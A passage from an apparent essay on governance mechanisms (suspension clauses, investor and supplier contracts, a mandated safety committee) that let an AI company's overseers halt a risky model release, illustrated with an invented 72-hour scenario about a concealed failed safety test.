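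Protecting pay removes one reason for staff to leave together. For 600 employees who earn an average of $25,000 a month, guaranteeing 90 days' pay would cost at most $45 million. But if each also holds $5 million in shares, the guarantee leaves another $3 billion unprotected. Employment contracts and the share plan can at least let shares keep vesting during a suspension. Under section 143, the company may also lend money to employees when its directors expect this to benefit the company, which could help those who were counting on a delayed share sale. However, guaranteed pay also makes it less risky for employees to join a revolt.

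A clause could bar the computing supplier from ending its contract over a change of management for 90 days, like the stay on a failed bank's contracts. The supplier will want payment for this, and the clause would protect foolish overseers as well as wise ones. A promise not to recruit the company's staff would be even more useful, but such agreements between companies can break competition law, and rivals that hadn't signed one could still recruit the staff.

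Investors can make similar promises through a contract under section 122(18). They might agree to keep a share sale open at the same price for 45 days, or not to vote for the executive's return until the investigation is over. A company has the most leverage to get these terms when investors are competing to fund it. If it asks after a scandal, they will probably refuse.

### Notice, expiry and review

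The overseers should tell public authorities about a confirmed danger at the same time as they tell staff. Officials can warn a water utility, which a company's trustees can't do credibly on their own, and they can preserve evidence if the overseers lose the dispute. OpenAI's overseers would naturally turn to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A listed company must generally report a chief executive's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. But an official may leak the news or press for whichever outcome voters prefer, so the notice should state the facts without requesting anything.

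Every temporary measure should lapse on a fixed date unless the overseers vote to renew it. Otherwise, a two-week halt can turn into ongoing control of the company. A fixed date also gives the executive a reason to stall, so the countdown should pause while he withholds records.

A reviewer whom neither side can choose during the dispute should then examine both his conduct and theirs. The company could contract with a law firm or retired judge years in advance and commit to publishing the findings with narrow redactions. The reviewer's knowledge might be out of date by the time it is needed, and a firm that hopes for other work from the company would have the same conflict of interest as a hired evaluator.

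These terms belong in different documents, because each has to bind different people.

| Term | Where to put it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers and expiry dates | Charter | Directors and shareholders together |
| Emergency committee and voting rules | Charter, tied to the overseers' share where there is one | Directors and shareholders, generally with the overseers' consent |
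| Method of choosing an interim chief executive | Bylaws, with the names on a separate list | Shareholders, and directors if the charter allows it |
| Terms of a paid suspension | The chief executive's employment contract | The company and the executive |
| Pay and vesting | Employment contracts and share plan | The company and each employee, for rights already granted |
| Computing supply | Supply contract | The company and the supplier |
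| Investors' promises | Contract under section 122(18) | The company and the investors who signed |
| First statement to staff | Board policy | Any majority of directors |
| Notice to authorities | Charter, or an agreement with the authority | Directors and shareholders, or the company and the authority |
| Later review | Contract with the reviewer | The company and the reviewer |

Several rows share a weakness because they rely on a contract between the company and one other party. Such a contract lasts only as long as both want it, and the chief executive normally manages the company's contracts. The charter should therefore require the overseers' consent before anyone weakens a contract the procedure depends on.

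### A committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen would make some of these arrangements compulsory. They want states to amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, much as listed companies have audit committees. The committee would have three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and the private sector. They would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

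A legal requirement has an advantage over all the clauses above, because founders could not drop it when it became inconvenient. Competitors would bear the same burden, at least if they were incorporated in a state with the same law. Otherwise, a company could avoid the requirement by reincorporating in a state without it.

However, the committee could only review, recommend and audit, with no power to halt a release or suspend an executive. It would make someone more likely to find the failed test, but the decision would remain with a board on which investors may hold most of the seats. Its independent members might also have a financial stake in the outcome, since an independent director may own shares in the company and an expert from another AI lab might own shares in a competitor. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association keep a list of candidates,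 but the association's members are among the investors whom the committee might have to defy.

The main evidence for the proposal is that safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 because they thought the company was neglecting their concerns. Their departure is a reason to doubt OpenAI's structure at the time, but it doesn't show that an advisory committee would have kept them there. The proposal would be much stronger if the law also let the committee order a short halt and a paid suspension, both with expiry dates.

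### Seventy-two hours

Suppose the company with the water-utility model has 600 employees and a share sale due in a month. Its five overseers are directors who make up its emergency committee. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, nine days before the launch, the engineer decides to speak up.

With the preparations in place, she calls the overseers' own lawyer, whose number every employee has, and gives the reference number of the test. The test is missing from the signed list, which triggers an inquiry. By noon three overseers have voted to hold the release for two weeks and preserve all records. They tell the chief executive only that a test needs repeating. They have asked for more data before other launches, so he has no particular reason to suspect they know more.

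An evaluator takes a copy of the model from the release servers and begins its 100 attempts. By Tuesday morning six have succeeded. The lawyer has found a draft of the board's papers that includes the result, a final version that omits it, and a message in which the chief executive asked for the change. At 2 p.m. the overseers hear from the chief executive, who says that the test was badly designed and that he always meant to repeat it. This might explain why he doubted the result, but not why he hid it. Four of the five overseers vote to suspend him.

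At 4 p.m. the head of operations, who agreed a year earlier to stand in, speaks to the whole staff. She lists the six successes, describes the two versions of the board's papers, and promises a report within 30 days. Staff pay is guaranteed, and the buyers in the share sale have already agreed to keep their offer open at the same price. The overseers notify the authorities at the same time as she speaks.

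A petition for the chief executive's return appears that night, and by Wednesday evening 280 people have signed it. The overseers invite its organisers to give evidence to the reviewer but refuse to end the suspension. A rival is calling the best researchers, and the procedure cannot stop them from leaving. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, eleven people have resigned, the computers are still running, and the launch is on hold.

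Without the preparations, the engineer doesn't know whom to call. On Monday evening she reaches an overseer through a former colleague and sends him screenshots. He asks the company's general counsel what they mean, and the general counsel tells the chief executive. By Tuesday noon the investors on the board have heard that some directors are plotting. No evaluator has access to the model, so the overseers must either trust the screenshots or do nothing.

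If they do nothing, the model goes on sale the following Wednesday. Suppose instead that they dismiss the chief executive on Tuesday night because nobody drafted a suspension clause. They promote a colleague they asked an hour earlier. A lawyer they hired that afternoon advises them to say only that they have lost confidence in him. On Wednesday the buyers pause the share sale, and the cloud supplier offers jobs to the whole staff. By Thursday morning 540 people have threatened to leave, and the overseers are negotiating his return, with the launch still six days away.

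These endings are invented, and the second is modelled on OpenAI, so comparing them cannot prove that preparation works. A well-prepared board could still lose if there were 580 signatures instead of 280. But the halt does not depend on the board winning. Even if the chief executive came back on Friday, the authorities would have the evaluator's result on record, and he would have to persuade the overseers or their successors to release the model. A company that will accept only part of the procedure should therefore begin with a lawyer for the overseers, an evaluator with access to the model, and the right to order a short halt. These three measures cost little and don't require anyone to find a new chief executive.

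Now suppose the engineer is honest but wrong. The failed test used an old copy of the model, made before the company added the safeguard, so the head of safety left the test off her list and out of the board's papers. With the preparations, Monday goes as before. By Tuesday morning the evaluator has made 100 attempts without success, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the safeguard failed once in twenty attempts. The lawyer finds a note explaining the omission. The overseers lift the halt that afternoon, eight days before the launch. The company has lost no sales, nobody has accused the chief executive in public, and the engineer keeps her job. Without the preparations, the overseers would have the same screenshots as if the engineer were right, and no way to tell whether she was.

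The procedure could still fail if the evaluator tested the old copy too. The evaluator's six successes would be real, but they would not be evidence about the product. The note would still clear the chief executive if the lawyer found it. If she missed it and took his request to remove the result as proof of concealment, the overseers would suspend an innocent man and announce their reasons to 600 people. The review might reinstate him within a month with his pay intact, but many employees would remember the accusation, and the overseers would be less likely to believe the next engineer who brought them a warning.
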